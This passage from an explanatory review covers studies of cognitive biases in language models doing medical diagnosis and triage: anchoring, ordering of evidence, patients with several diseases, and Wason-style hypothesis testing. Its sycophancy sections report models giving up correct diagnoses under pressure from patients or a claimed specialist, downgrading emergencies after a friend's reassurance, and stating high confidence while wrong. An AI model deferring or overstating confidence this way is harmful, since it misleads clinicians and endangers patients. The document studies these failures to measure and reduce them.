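Part of the explanation is that the models avoided the ends of the scale. They put most patients at level 2 or 3, both after the opening and at the end, and tended to rate level 1 patients as less urgent than they were. With equal numbers of patients at each level, a model that only answers 2 or 3 cannot score above 0.5, however well it sorts patients between the two. All six models scored below 0.5 on the simulated conversations. They scored 0.59 or higher on the written records, so they must have used more of the scale there, which means the habit depends on the format.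 Avoiding the ends of the scale could produce low scores, ratings that do not respond to later details, and strong agreement between models without any anchoring. The models also did not simply miss the warning signs. In the later turns of level 1 conversations, there were on average 3.8 red flags that Claude and GPT-5.5 both identified, compared with 1.8 at level 5.

The paper's other main evidence is surprisal, −ln(probability the model gives to the correct level), which Srirag and colleagues could compute for the four models with downloadable weights. Surprisal rose steadily through the simulated conversations, by 0.74 to 1.82 in total. They take this to mean that new evidence moved the models away from the truth.

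Growing confidence could have the same effect. Suppose a model assigns 90% to a wrong level and 5% to the correct one, for a surprisal of 3.0. If it later assigns them 98% and 1%, its surprisal rises to 4.6, although its answer has not changed. The actual values fit this explanation. Every model's average surprisal was above 1.61 from the start, which is what equal probabilities for the five levels would give. Gemma 4 31B had the highest surprisal, 10.27 by the end, but also the best kappa of the six models. The extra evidence does seem to have affected the models, mainly by raising their confidence in answers that were no more accurate.

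### Other tests of order

Order has a clearer effect in some other experiments, though it does not always favour what comes first. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, found that diagnostic accuracy depended on the order and amount of information a model received. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) ran a newer version of the test on notes about children with possible appendicitis. Swapping two blocks of sentences made several models less accurate, even though the facts stayed the same. This shows that those models are sensitive to order, but not that they anchor on the first findings, because a model that gives too much weight to the end of a note could also lose accuracy.

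Outside medicine, *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* found the opposite effect to anchoring. People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all rated guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came last. The effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2 than in the older GPT-4o.

Feng and colleagues also ran a companion to their order test, which gives a rough idea of how much of the disagreement they found could be general instability. They added either a repeated finding or irrelevant text to a case. Neither contains new diagnostic information, but the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5–34.4% of comparisons. This figure cannot be subtracted from the order test's because the companion test counts next responses and the order test counts final outcomes. Still, the result suggests that some of the apparent order effect is sensitivity to any change in the text.

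Feng and colleagues also planted misleading findings in 318 cases. When planted early, a strongly misleading finding lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than a weakly misleading one, and some of the extra belief in the wrong disease remained after all the genuine evidence had arrived. This resembles anchoring, but misleading findings also shifted the models' beliefs when they came after the evidence was already sufficient.

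Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, tested timing more directly. Reversing a sequence that began with the most useful facts cut the score from 70.3% to 44.3%. This drop does not by itself show anchoring, because the score averages accuracy over the first six steps, and even an ideal reasoner would score lower if the best facts came later. A better test started from consultations in which the model had the wrong diagnosis. Adding a decisive fact the model had not obtained corrected the diagnosis 38.8 points more often than adding a comparison fact from the same case. If the model had been anchored, the decisive fact should have helped less after twelve questions than after one. Ling found no clear difference, though the comparison used only 33 cases.

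### Patients with more than one disease

When a model must ask for evidence, what it learns first can also affect the diagnosis by influencing its later questions. Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CLIMB*, using simulated patients with up to four conditions at once.

The simulated patients are based on ePOCT+, a decision algorithm for sick children, and DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic adult and child records. A program draws each patient's conditions, favouring common ones and ones that tend to occur together. It then merges the findings for those conditions and adds one or two unrelated complaints. It rejects any patient whose findings contradict each other, or who has a condition with no finding of its own. The model being tested starts with the patient's age, sex and opening complaint, may ask up to 20 questions, and must then pick every condition the patient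 has from a list.

Six models took the test with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. None named exactly the right set of conditions in more than 10% of consultations. Even when given the complete DDXPlus record, they did so only 4–26% of the time. A simple statistical model that the researchers trained on about 80,000 patients from the same generator recovered 79% of the sets even when there were four conditions, so the records contained enough information to do much better. The researchers did not test human doctors.

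To measure the effect of how a consultation opens, Kesmen and colleagues created 195 patients, each with two equally serious diseases, and ran every consultation twice. One version opened with the first disease's initial complaint and two further findings that the second disease does not share. The other version did the same for the second disease.

| Share of consultations | GPT-5.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
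| Named the disease in the opening | 65% | 58% |
| Named the other disease | 32% | 41% |
| Named both | 17% | 24% |

Because each disease's findings came first in some cases, the gap cannot come from one disease being easier to recognise. It is still not a pure measure of bias, because the model starts with three findings of one disease and has to ask questions to discover the other. An unbiased doctor with a limited number of questions might show some gap too.

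A different analysis suggests that the model's own questions contribute to anchoring. It covers four other models in consultations that opened with a single complaint. After each question, the model was given the transcript in a fresh call and listed the diseases that the transcript supported. The disease behind the opening complaint led an equally serious second disease by 8 points at the start and by 16 when the model stopped asking. The fresh call didn't include the model's earlier guesses, so a widening gap would have to come from the evidence the model had chosen to collect. However, the 16-point figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2 to 29 points.

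GPT-5.6 named the second disease more often when the opening also pointed to it. In 97 patients, the researchers replaced two symptoms specific to the first disease with two that both diseases cause. The model then named the second disease in 51% of consultations, up from 37%. It named both diseases in 32%, up from 27%, an increase that could be due to chance. Much of the gain therefore came from naming the second disease instead of the first.

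### Poor questions and poor interpretation

Kesmen and colleagues also compared GPT-5.6 with a decision tree, a program that chooses each question based on the previous answers. For this comparison, each simulated patient had one or two of seven respiratory diseases, and both systems chose from the same 49 questions. The tree was trained on 10,752 other simulated patients to pick the question that would most reduce the uncertainty at each point. It named exactly the right diseases in 92.9% of patients with one disease, after an average of 10.0 questions, and in 81.5% of those with two, after an average of 7.5. GPT-5.6 nearly always used all 20 questions it was allowed and named exactly the right diseases in 35.7% and 17.3% of patients, respectively.

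To separate the effect of the questions asked from the effect of how the answers were interpreted, the researchers gave the same collected answers to a fresh call to GPT-5.6 and to a set of statistical models trained on the simulated patients. The table shows how often each named exactly the right diseases.

| Source of the evidence | GPT-5.6, one disease | GPT-5.6, two diseases | Statistical reader, one disease | Statistical reader, two diseases |
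|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6's questions | 32.7% | 13.7% | 73.8% | 45.8% |
| The tree's questions | 47.0% | 23.2% | 89.3% | 73.2% |
| The complete record | 42.3% | 26.2% | 85.7% | 78.6% |

Both readers did better with the tree's evidence than with GPT-5.6's, so the model had asked poor questions. But its poor interpretation of the evidence lowered its results more. For patients with two diseases, using the tree's evidence raised GPT-5.6's result from 13.7% to 23.2%, while giving GPT-5.6's original evidence to the statistical reader raised the result to 45.8%.

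The comparison puts GPT-5.6 at a disadvantage because the tree and the statistical reader had learned how often each symptom occurs in these artificial patients, whereas GPT-5.6 had to rely on what it had learned about real ones. The scoring also gives no credit for an answer that includes an extra disease, and GPT-5.6 named two or more diseases in 42% of consultations with patients who had only one. A more lenient measure is the share of the true diseases found. By that measure, GPT-5.6 scored 78.0% and the statistical reader 94.0% when given the complete records of patients with two diseases.

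### The single-hypothesis tracker

Kesmen and colleagues summarise the failures with an idealised doctor they call a single-hypothesis tracker. This doctor divides 100% of its belief among the candidate diseases, as though a patient could have only one, so it can become more confident of tuberculosis only by becoming less confident of heart failure or another disease. It also asks only about findings linked to the disease it currently thinks most likely. Its opposite, a set tracker, treats each disease as a separate yes-or-no question, so it can think heart failure and tuberculosis both 90% likely in the same patient.

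The model also explains why such a doctor would see little point in further questions. Let ε be the belief that does not belong to the favourite, and n the number of candidate diseases. For ε up to one half, the average information this doctor can expect from any question is at most

h(ε) + ε × log₂(n − 1) bits

where h(ε) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability ε. A yes-or-no answer can provide up to 1 bit. With 49 candidates, a doctor who is 95% sure of the favourite can expect no more than 0.57 bits from a question, and one who is 99% sure no more than 0.14. A second disease may be entirely unexplored, but this doctor counts it only as a rival to a diagnosis that already looks settled. The result would be search satisficing, even if the first diagnosis is correct.

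This account can be tested by checking whether a second disease makes the first harder to find. For a doctor who judges each disease separately, it should not, apart from any findings the two share. With the complete record, GPT-5.6 recognised a given disease in 85.7% of patients who had it alone and 77.4% of those who also had another, a loss of 8.3 points. The statistical reader lost 3.6 points on the same patients, and the difference between the two losses could be due to chance. With only the tree's evidence, GPT-5.6 lost 11.3 points and the reader 2.4, a clear difference. These results support the account moderately, and less when the model has all the findings.

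The name also does not fully fit the answers. When the respiratory patients had two diseases, GPT-5.6 named at least two in 76% of consultations, but when it named exactly two, the pair was right only 29% of the time. It may have been listing alternative explanations for the same complaint, as in a differential diagnosis, although the task was to list diseases that were all present. Kesmen and colleagues do not claim that the tracker describes how a language model computes its answer.

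### When the model has to keep asking

The models still missed diseases when they asked more questions, so stopping too soon cannot be their only fault. In free conversation, GPT-5.6 stopped after a median of seven questions. The researchers made it continue for up to 20 and had a fresh call list the supported diseases after each answer. By the end, the lists contained on average 1.3 correct diseases for patients with two, 1.4 for patients with three and 1.9 for patients with four. The extra questions mostly added wrong diseases, so the overlap between the lists and the patients' actual diseases did not improve. For patients with just one disease, four other models did worse with more questions, and the share of exactly correct lists fell from 25% after three questions to 15% at the end.

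In Feng and colleagues' test, models received the missing evidence without asking for it, so those that answered too early could often have reached the right diagnosis by waiting. In *CLIMB*, the model had to ask for the evidence, and it tended to keep asking about the disease that the initial information suggested.

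## Accepting a diagnosis that someone else suggests

The early guess sometimes comes from the patient, a referring doctor's notes, or another model in a team of agents. Many researchers test for bias by putting a wrong diagnosis into the prompt. Some call the result confirmation bias, although a model that drops its own correct diagnosis for the suggested one is doing nearly the opposite, because it abandons the hypothesis it held.

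### Sycophancy and reasonable trust

In language models, deference to the user is called sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes it as a tendency to align with a user's stated or implied beliefs, often at the expense of the truth. Deference is the broader term, because a model can also defer to someone other than the user, such as a specialist quoted in the notes. Training is one likely source of sycophancy. Developers adjust models toward the answers people prefer, and *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) argues that this inadvertently promotes agreement.

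A model is sometimes right to agree with a suggested diagnosis, since a suggestion from a reliable source is evidence, especially if the source has seen something the model has not. But a patient who repeats a claim adds no new evidence for it.

Most experiments on deference report only how much harm wrong suggestions do, so a model that ignored every suggestion would get the best possible score. To find out whether a model trusts people too much, an experimenter would also have to offer it correct suggestions and count how often they help.

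### Seven sentences added to exam questions

*Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) introduced BiasMedQA, an early benchmark of this kind that later studies have reused. The benchmark adds a sentence naming a wrong answer after each of 1,273 *MedQA* questions. This sentence has seven versions, each labelled with a bias known from human doctors. The models had to reply with a single letter.

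| Label | What the sentence tells the model about the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Self-diagnosis | The patient is convinced that medical sources support it |
| Recency | The model recently gave this diagnosis to a similar patient |
| Confirmation | The model was previously confident that it was correct |
| Frequency | Doctors most often make this diagnosis |
| Cultural | People from the patient's culture often treat it with herbal remedies |
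| Status quo | The model's hospital has been using it for ten years |
| False consensus | The model believes that most of its colleagues favour it |

GPT-4 answered 72.7% of the original questions correctly and lost about 5 points on average across the seven sentences. The average loss was 7.7 points for Mixtral 8x7B, 9.6 for PMC Llama 13B, 17.8 for GPT-3.5, 17.9 for PaLM 2 and 20.1 for Llama 2 70B. PMC Llama, the only one of the six with specialised medical training, had less accuracy to lose because it started at 33.4%.

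The false-consensus sentence lowered the models' accuracy the most, by 24.9 points on average. It brought GPT-3.5 down to 23.9%, about what guessing would achieve with four or five options. The frequency sentence lowered average accuracy by 18.2 points, the recency sentence by 12.9, and the sentence labelled confirmation bias by 8.1, the smallest drop. GPT-4's accuracy fell 14.0 points with the false-consensus sentence but only 0.2 with the confirmation sentence, and a drop of 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

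That 0.2 does not show that GPT-4 was free of confirmation bias, because the model had only disregarded an unsupported claim about its own past. The sentence reads "You were previously confident", but GPT-4 had not formed any earlier view of the case. The sentence also comes after all the findings, so the model has no later evidence to misread and no question to ask.

All seven sentences test roughly the same thing, which is how far a model moves towards an answer that the prompt mentions. Some movement is defensible, because if most colleagues really did favour a diagnosis, that would be good evidence for it, and better evidence than one similar patient last week. The larger drops in accuracy from the consensus and frequency sentences fit that ranking. The drop from the cultural sentence is harder to defend, because that sentence doesn't claim that the answer is right, yet it lowered the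 models' accuracy more on average than the confirmation sentence did.

### A warning and two kinds of example

Schmidgall and colleagues tried three debiasing methods. The first was a short warning matched to the misleading sentence. For false consensus, the warning was that a widely held belief can be wrong. The second was a sample question with an answer that follows the misleading sentence, and a note that this answer is incorrect. The third added an example answered correctly despite the misleading sentence.

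The warning raised average accuracy by 3.5 to 6.5 points in every model except PMC Llama, where it made no difference. Examples had less consistent effects. GPT-3.5 gained 4.3 points from the bad example and 5.2 from the pair, while Llama 2 lost 4.1 points with the pair, probably because the prompt was longer and the model's context is limited. PaLM 2 refused to answer nearly all the prompts that contained examples.

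GPT-4 did best with both examples, averaging 75.2%. That is 2.5 points above the 72.7% it scored on the original questions, which had no misleading sentence. Cancelling the effect of the sentence could at most bring the score back to 72.7%, so at least part of the gain must have another cause.

The improvement could simply come from seeing examples, which often improve a model's exam answers whether or not bias is involved. Giving GPT-4 the same examples followed by questions without a misleading sentence would test this, but the paper's main text doesn't report such a control.

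GPT-4 may also have learned to eliminate the option named in the sentence, which is wrong in both examples and in every test question. If there are five options and GPT-4's mistakes are spread evenly over the four wrong ones, about a quarter of its mistakes, or 6.8% of all questions, would fall on the named option. Eliminating that option and getting just over a third of those questions right would raise its score by 2.5 points. The recency results are at least compatible with this explanation. The bad example alone raised GPT-4's score from 67.9% to 74.2%, although it contains no correct answer from which GPT-4 could learn any medicine.

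A model that rejects every suggested diagnosis would be unsafe in a hospital, where the suggestion is often right. Including some correct suggestions in the test would distinguish such a model from a less biased one, because only the less biased model would keep its gains.

*LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* reports a newer run of the benchmark on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, each with and without reasoning. Examples cut the odds of a biased response to 0.1 times their former level in Llama and 0.25 times in Qwen, while a general instruction to avoid bias cut them to 0.6 times in both. Models that simply ruled out the named option would show the same reductions, so the same doubt applies here. The reasoning versions were more accurate overall but not consistently protected against bias, and in Llama reasoning increased the effect of the frequency and recency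 sentences.

### Same facts, different wording

*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study by Wang and Redelmeier in *NEJM AI* (2024), for which they wrote ten vignettes, each in two versions with the same clinical facts. The study has no wrong answer for a model to rule out. Wang and Redelmeier asked GPT-4 to answer as 500 different clinicians, varying details such as specialty and experience. The responses are not 500 independent opinions, because one model produced them all and the details made no significant difference.

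GPT-4 showed nine of the ten biases. It recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of answers when the vignette gave survival rates and in 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates, a gap of 63 points, compared with 34 in earlier studies of physicians. It always listed pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, among the possible diagnoses when the vignette began with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when it began with the patient's history of chronic lung disease. This is a much clearer order effect than Srirag and colleagues found in the newer models that judged urgency. GPT-4 took the prevalence of a disease into account almost perfectly when interpreting a screening test, which people commonly fail to do.

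Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro had different biases. In the vignette about giving in to pressure, it was less likely to order a test when someone requested it. Therefore, not every model of that generation deferred in every setting.

### When the suggestion comes from a specialist

Two studies from 2026 varied how authoritative the suggestion appeared. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, wrote 200 cases in Turkish, half with an image and half in text only. They asked five models for the most likely diagnosis in three separate sessions. One prompt contained no suggestion, another stated that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a plausible wrong diagnosis, and a third attributed the same diagnosis to a specialist in the field. The table shows the share of correct answers.

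| Model | No suggestion | Unattributed suggestion | Specialist's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 57.5% | 43.5% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 65.0% | 53.0% | 32.5% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 50.5% | 39.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5% | 39.0% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 44.0% |

Because the wrong diagnosis stayed the same, the extra loss in the last column comes from the attribution. Each model answered each prompt only once, so some individual changes are random, but all five models moved in the same direction.

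Trusting the specialist may have been reasonable, because the models were right 58.8% of the time without help and a real specialist might well do better. The models' reported confidence is more worrying. With the specialist's suggestion, it still averaged 76.7% while accuracy was 35.5%. It was no higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, so a dentist could not have used it to tell them apart.

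Accuracy also doesn't measure the whole effect. In cases that a model got wrong without a suggestion, adding the specialist's wrong diagnosis led it to give that diagnosis 37–66% of the time, depending on the model. This did not change its accuracy, because one wrong answer replaced another. But a specialist who had made that mistake would see the model appear to confirm it.

Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto tested ten models, five of them reasoning models, on 400 multiple-choice questions like those in American radiology board exams. The Radiological Society of North America's account, *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, gives the average accuracy with each type of misleading prompt.

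| Prompt | Text questions | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading content | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Confident, expert-like statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
| Hint that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Prominent but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Scores on image questions fell well below that, so the prompts must have been steering the models towards particular wrong answers rather than just confusing them. The misleading fact, which the researchers classed as anchoring, lowered scores the least in both columns.

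Dietrich's team tried two remedies. Telling the models to find and disregard misleading cues raised accuracy by 5.6% on text questions and 15.8% on image questions. Showing them one example of a biased prompt leading to a wrong answer raised it by 4.0% and 24.9%, respectively. Neither remedy restored the original accuracy, and the example could have taught the models to rule out an option, as in BiasMedQA.

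It is unclear whether images make models more deferential in general. Geduk and colleagues found no significant overall difference between image and text cases, though their cases required a free-text diagnosis and the image and text cases involved different patients. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and Siauw, 2026) also examined the written reasoning of models that interpret images. When a user kept asserting a wrong answer about pathology images, the most affected model's reasoning showed sycophancy in 95.7% of cases.

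### A friend's reassurance

A suggestion can be about how serious an illness is rather than what it is. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's health chatbot on 60 clinician-written vignettes covering 21 areas of medicine, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. In some versions, a relative or friend played down the symptoms.

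According to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, such remarks shifted the chatbot's advice towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7, enough to raise a 10% chance to about 57%. The patient's race and gender had no significant effect. The chatbot recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

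The chatbot appears to have given the friend's reassurance far too much weight, which makes this a case of deference rather than anchoring, the term Ramaswamy's team used for the effect of the remarks. Unlike a number on a wheel of fortune, a friend's reassurance can be informative, because a friend who is with the patient may have noticed something relevant.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, dispute the 52% figure. The original prompts made the chatbot choose one of four letters and forbade clarifying questions. When the three researchers tested their own version of an asthma emergency, three of five models chose the emergency letter in 0–24% of runs but always recommended emergency care when they could answer freely. The researchers did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so they could not show that the format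 caused its errors.

Their results give more support to the finding about reassurance. They ran the original prompts for two emergencies, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 16 prompts without the reassuring remark and in 3 of 16 with it. Both groups of prompts used the same format, so the format alone cannot explain the difference, but having to choose a letter could turn a slight change in judgement into a change of category. Two models and two cases are too few to show how common the effect is.

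### Objections that add no evidence

In conversation, a patient can reject a model's diagnosis and keep arguing. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models respond to this, using 1,391 cases. Each model read a case and listed its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then replied three times without adding any symptoms, and the model updated its list after each reply.

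The researchers varied how wrong the patient's belief was. The patient might name a plausible alternative, an unrelated disease, an unrelated organ or an invented disease, such as "Avernex syndrome". On average, the models moved a plausible alternative to the top of the list in 32.1% of conversations. The average across plausible, unrelated and invented diseases was 23.2%. In another 19.5% of conversations, the leading diagnosis changed to one the patient had not mentioned.

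The patient's manner also affected how often the models adopted the patient's belief. They did so 43.0% of the time when patients described their case as rare and said that doctors had long dismissed them. The averages ranged from 12.6% to 21.9% for patients who cited websites, quoted another AI system or feared the model's diagnosis.

When a control patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease, the leading diagnosis still changed in 65.0% of conversations, more than with most of the patients who had a diagnosis in mind. Unlike a named disease, which the model can check against the symptoms, a bare objection contains almost no information about the illness, so a model is usually right to keep a well-supported first diagnosis. High confidence gave only limited protection. After a bare objection, the models gave up diagnoses they had rated 5 out of 5 for confidence in 26.7% to 93.5%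 of conversations.

When the patient only asked a neutral follow-up question, GPT-5.6 Luna still dropped 19.5% of the diagnoses it had rated 5 out of 5. Some of the changes it made under pressure were therefore due to ordinary instability rather than deference.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of a false claim in the opening question with that of the same claim made after the model had answered. Their study, *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models, using 500 general medical questions instead of patient cases. The models endorsed the claim in 2.53% of trials when it came at the start and in 6.99% when it challenged a correct answer. If models tended to stick to their earlier answers, the challenge should have been less effective. However, the two rates come from different sets of trials, because the second includes only those in which the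 model's first answer was correct. The researchers also note that an earlier study, SycEval, found more sycophancy when the claim came first.

Citing several fake sources raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08% when the claim came first, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% when the claim came as a challenge. In their written reasoning, the models examined the fake sources more closely when responding to a challenge. The user's claimed profession also affected how the models responded to a challenge. Compared with a challenge from a layperson, one from a physician multiplied the odds of sycophancy by 2.62, one from a medical student by 2.19 and one from a nurse by only 1.23. Extra trust in a physician is reasonable, but it is hard to see why a medical student should persuade a model more than a nurse does.

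The rates are much lower than those of Manoranjan and colleagues, partly because the tasks differ. Ping and colleagues challenged the model once about a medical fact and counted only answers that adopted the false claim. In Manoranjan and colleagues' study, patients pressed the model three times about diagnoses that were often uncertain, and the larger totals include any change of the leading diagnosis. Ping and colleagues also found that sycophancy varied more between questions than between models, so the choice of questions alone can make a model appear more or less sycophantic.

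### Whether newer models resist better

Manoranjan and colleagues provide the clearest comparison because they tested nine models of different ages and sizes on the same patients. The table shows the results when the patient suggested a plausible alternative diagnosis.

| Model | Leading diagnosis changed |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% |
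| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% |

The newer models generally did better, and size does not fully explain this, since the small Qwen3.5-9B from 2026 changed its answer less often than the older and much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Medical training also seems to help, since MedGemma, a version of Gemma with such training, did better than Gemma. The models differed most on invented diseases, which Gemma adopted in 50.0% of conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

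Claude Sonnet 5 still adopted plausible suggestions in 10.7% of conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 15.7%. On the *MedQA* cases, each lost about 12 points of accuracy after three turns. These are the models available with free accounts, and the researchers tested them with reasoning off, so stronger settings might do better.

Comparisons across studies are much weaker than comparisons within one. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell by 39.0 points when simulated patients had fixed self-diagnoses, while GPT-4o's and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell by only 7 to 9. The newer models in Geduk's study lost 15.5 to 32.5 points when a specialist suggested a wrong diagnosis, but they had to name diagnoses in a narrow specialty. In that study, Gemini 3 was the most accurate model without a suggestion and lost the most when the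 specialist was wrong, so a high diagnostic score is a poor guide to how well a model will resist a wrong suggestion.

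## Confirmation bias in choosing what to ask and test

In an interactive case, the findings a model sees depend on the questions and tests it chooses, and an existing hypothesis can skew those choices even if nobody has suggested a diagnosis. Psychologists have studied this form of confirmation bias since 1960 with a guessing game about numbers, and researchers now use the same game to test language models.

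### The 2-4-6 task

Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They tried to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many students guessed something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two, and could test it with sets like 8, 10, 12. Such sets also fit the true rule, so testing them could not show the students that their guess was wrong.

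Six students announced the correct rule on their first try, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. For each student, Wason divided the number of sets that conflicted with the student's stated reasons by the number that agreed with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six who were right first time and 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. The six also tried more sets before announcing a rule, 8.0 on average against 3.7, so patience may explain part of their success. After Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted that rule in just over half of cases.

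### When it makes sense to test the favourite

Klayman and Ha (1987) argued in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that advising people to test cases their guess rules out confuses those cases with the ones most likely to prove the guess wrong. In Wason's task, where the guess is "goes up by two" and the true rule is "increasing numbers", only a set that breaks the guess can prove it wrong, because every set that fits the guess also fits the rule. But if the true rule were the narrower "consecutive even numbers", any set that broke the guess would also break the rule and get the expected no. Only a set that fits the guess, such as 1, 3, 5, could then expose the error.

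Klayman and Ha show that testing cases that fit the guess is the better way to find errors under two common conditions: what one is looking for is rare, and the guess covers about the right number of cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease and a doctor's rule for spotting it picks out 10 patients, of whom 6 have it. The rule is wrong about four patients it picks and misses four others. Checking a patient the rule picks exposes an error 40% of the time, while checking one of the other 990 does so only 0.4% of the time. When the guess is exactly the right size, the advantage is

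chance of exposing an error among cases that fit ÷ chance among cases that do not = (1 − p) ÷ p

where p is the share of cases that have the disease. Here it is 99 to 1.

This advice can reverse when one kind of error does more harm than the other. With a dangerous infectious disease, a missed case is worse than a false alarm, so it makes sense to check people whom the rule clears. Real evidence is also rarely conclusive, so one contrary result does not refute a hypothesis. Klayman and Ha find that the same conditions still favour testing cases that fit the hypothesis, after allowing for the errors that even the best possible rule would make.

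In studies of how people judge personality, participants who had to find out whether someone was an extrovert often chose questions such as what the person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts answer such questions similarly, so the answers barely help to tell them apart. These questions would be just as poor for testing whether the person is an introvert.

### What a clinical test is worth

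The same mistake is easy to make in a clinic. In another hypothetical example, a doctor thinks heart failure is twice as likely as miliary tuberculosis and can order one of two tests.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive in patients with heart failure | 90% | 30% |
| Positive in patients with tuberculosis | 85% | 90% |
| Chance of a positive result for this patient | 88% | 50% |
| Probability of heart failure after a positive result | 68% | 40% |
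| Probability of heart failure after a negative result | 57% | 93% |
| Expected information gain | 0.004 bits | 0.26 bits |

Test A is tempting because it is positive in nearly everyone with heart failure. The doctor will probably get a positive result and feel vindicated, although that result raises the probability of heart failure only from 67% to 68%. Neither result of test A would change the leading diagnosis, whereas a positive result on test B would.

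Expected information gain puts a number on this difference. The uncertainty about two diagnoses, when one has probability p, is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Uncertainty is 1 bit when both diagnoses are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The expected gain of a test is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it, with each result weighted by its probability. Before test B, the uncertainty is 0.92 bits. It becomes 0.97 after a positive result and 0.35 after a negative one. The two results are equally likely, so the average is 0.66 and the expected gain is 0.26. A positive result leaves the doctor slightly less sure than before, but it is the result that could prevent a wrong diagnosis.

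A test that is positive in 90% of patients with heart failure and 10% of those with tuberculosis would distinguish the two diseases very well, because the percentages are so far apart. This is true even if the doctor ordered it hoping to confirm heart failure. But information gain does not account for cost, discomfort or danger, so a doctor may be right to order a less informative test for a disease that would kill the patient overnight.

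### Language models play Wason's game

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned Wason's task into 80 games for language models. Each game starts with three numbers that fit four rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, 97, 67 and 37 are all prime, are all positive, never increase, and include at least one prime. In each of 45 rounds, the model guesses the hidden rule, proposes three numbers, and learns whether they fit it. Unlike Wason's students, the model must guess every round and is never told whether a guess is right. It solves the game if any of its guesses matches the hidden rule.

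The measure of confirmation bias is the ratio of incompatible to compatible tests:

I:C = number of tests that break the model's current guess ÷ number that fit it

Both figures are totals over all games, and a solved game counts only up to the first correct guess. Lower values mean more one-sided testing. A separate model turns each guess into a short program that checks whether the proposed numbers fit the guess. The measure assumes that the stated guess is the hypothesis the model holds. When the researchers regenerated 100 of Qwen3-8B's guesses from the same point in the game, the new guesses agreed with the originals 81.6% of the time, so the assumption is reasonable but imperfect.

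Eight models played, three of them both with and without reasoning mode, so the paper lists eleven. The table shows the share of games solved, with I:C in brackets. The last two columns are for remedies that the researchers added to the prompt.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without reasoning mode** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% (0.35) | 6% (0.30) | 8% (0.57) |
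| Qwen3-14B | 23% (0.72) | 29% (0.90) | 13% (0.41) |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% (0.50) | 36% (0.63) | 10% (0.46) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% (0.37) | 38% (0.50) | 20% (0.53) |
| GPT-4o | 11% (0.25) | 16% (0.17) | 14% (0.34) |
| **With reasoning mode** | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% (0.15) | 36% (0.35) | 40% (0.55) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% (0.19) | 48% (0.26) | 58% (0.40) |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% (0.14) | 61% (0.54) | 60% (0.77) |
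| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35% (0.32) | 46% (0.48) | 50% (0.61) |
| QwQ-32B | 50% (0.36) | 59% (0.37) | 58% (0.81) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (0.66) | 78% (0.75) | 78% (0.77) |

With the ordinary prompt, every model mostly tested numbers that fitted its guess. GPT-4o solved nine games, all with its first guess, before testing anything. In the other 71 games, it did not find the rule in 45 rounds of testing.

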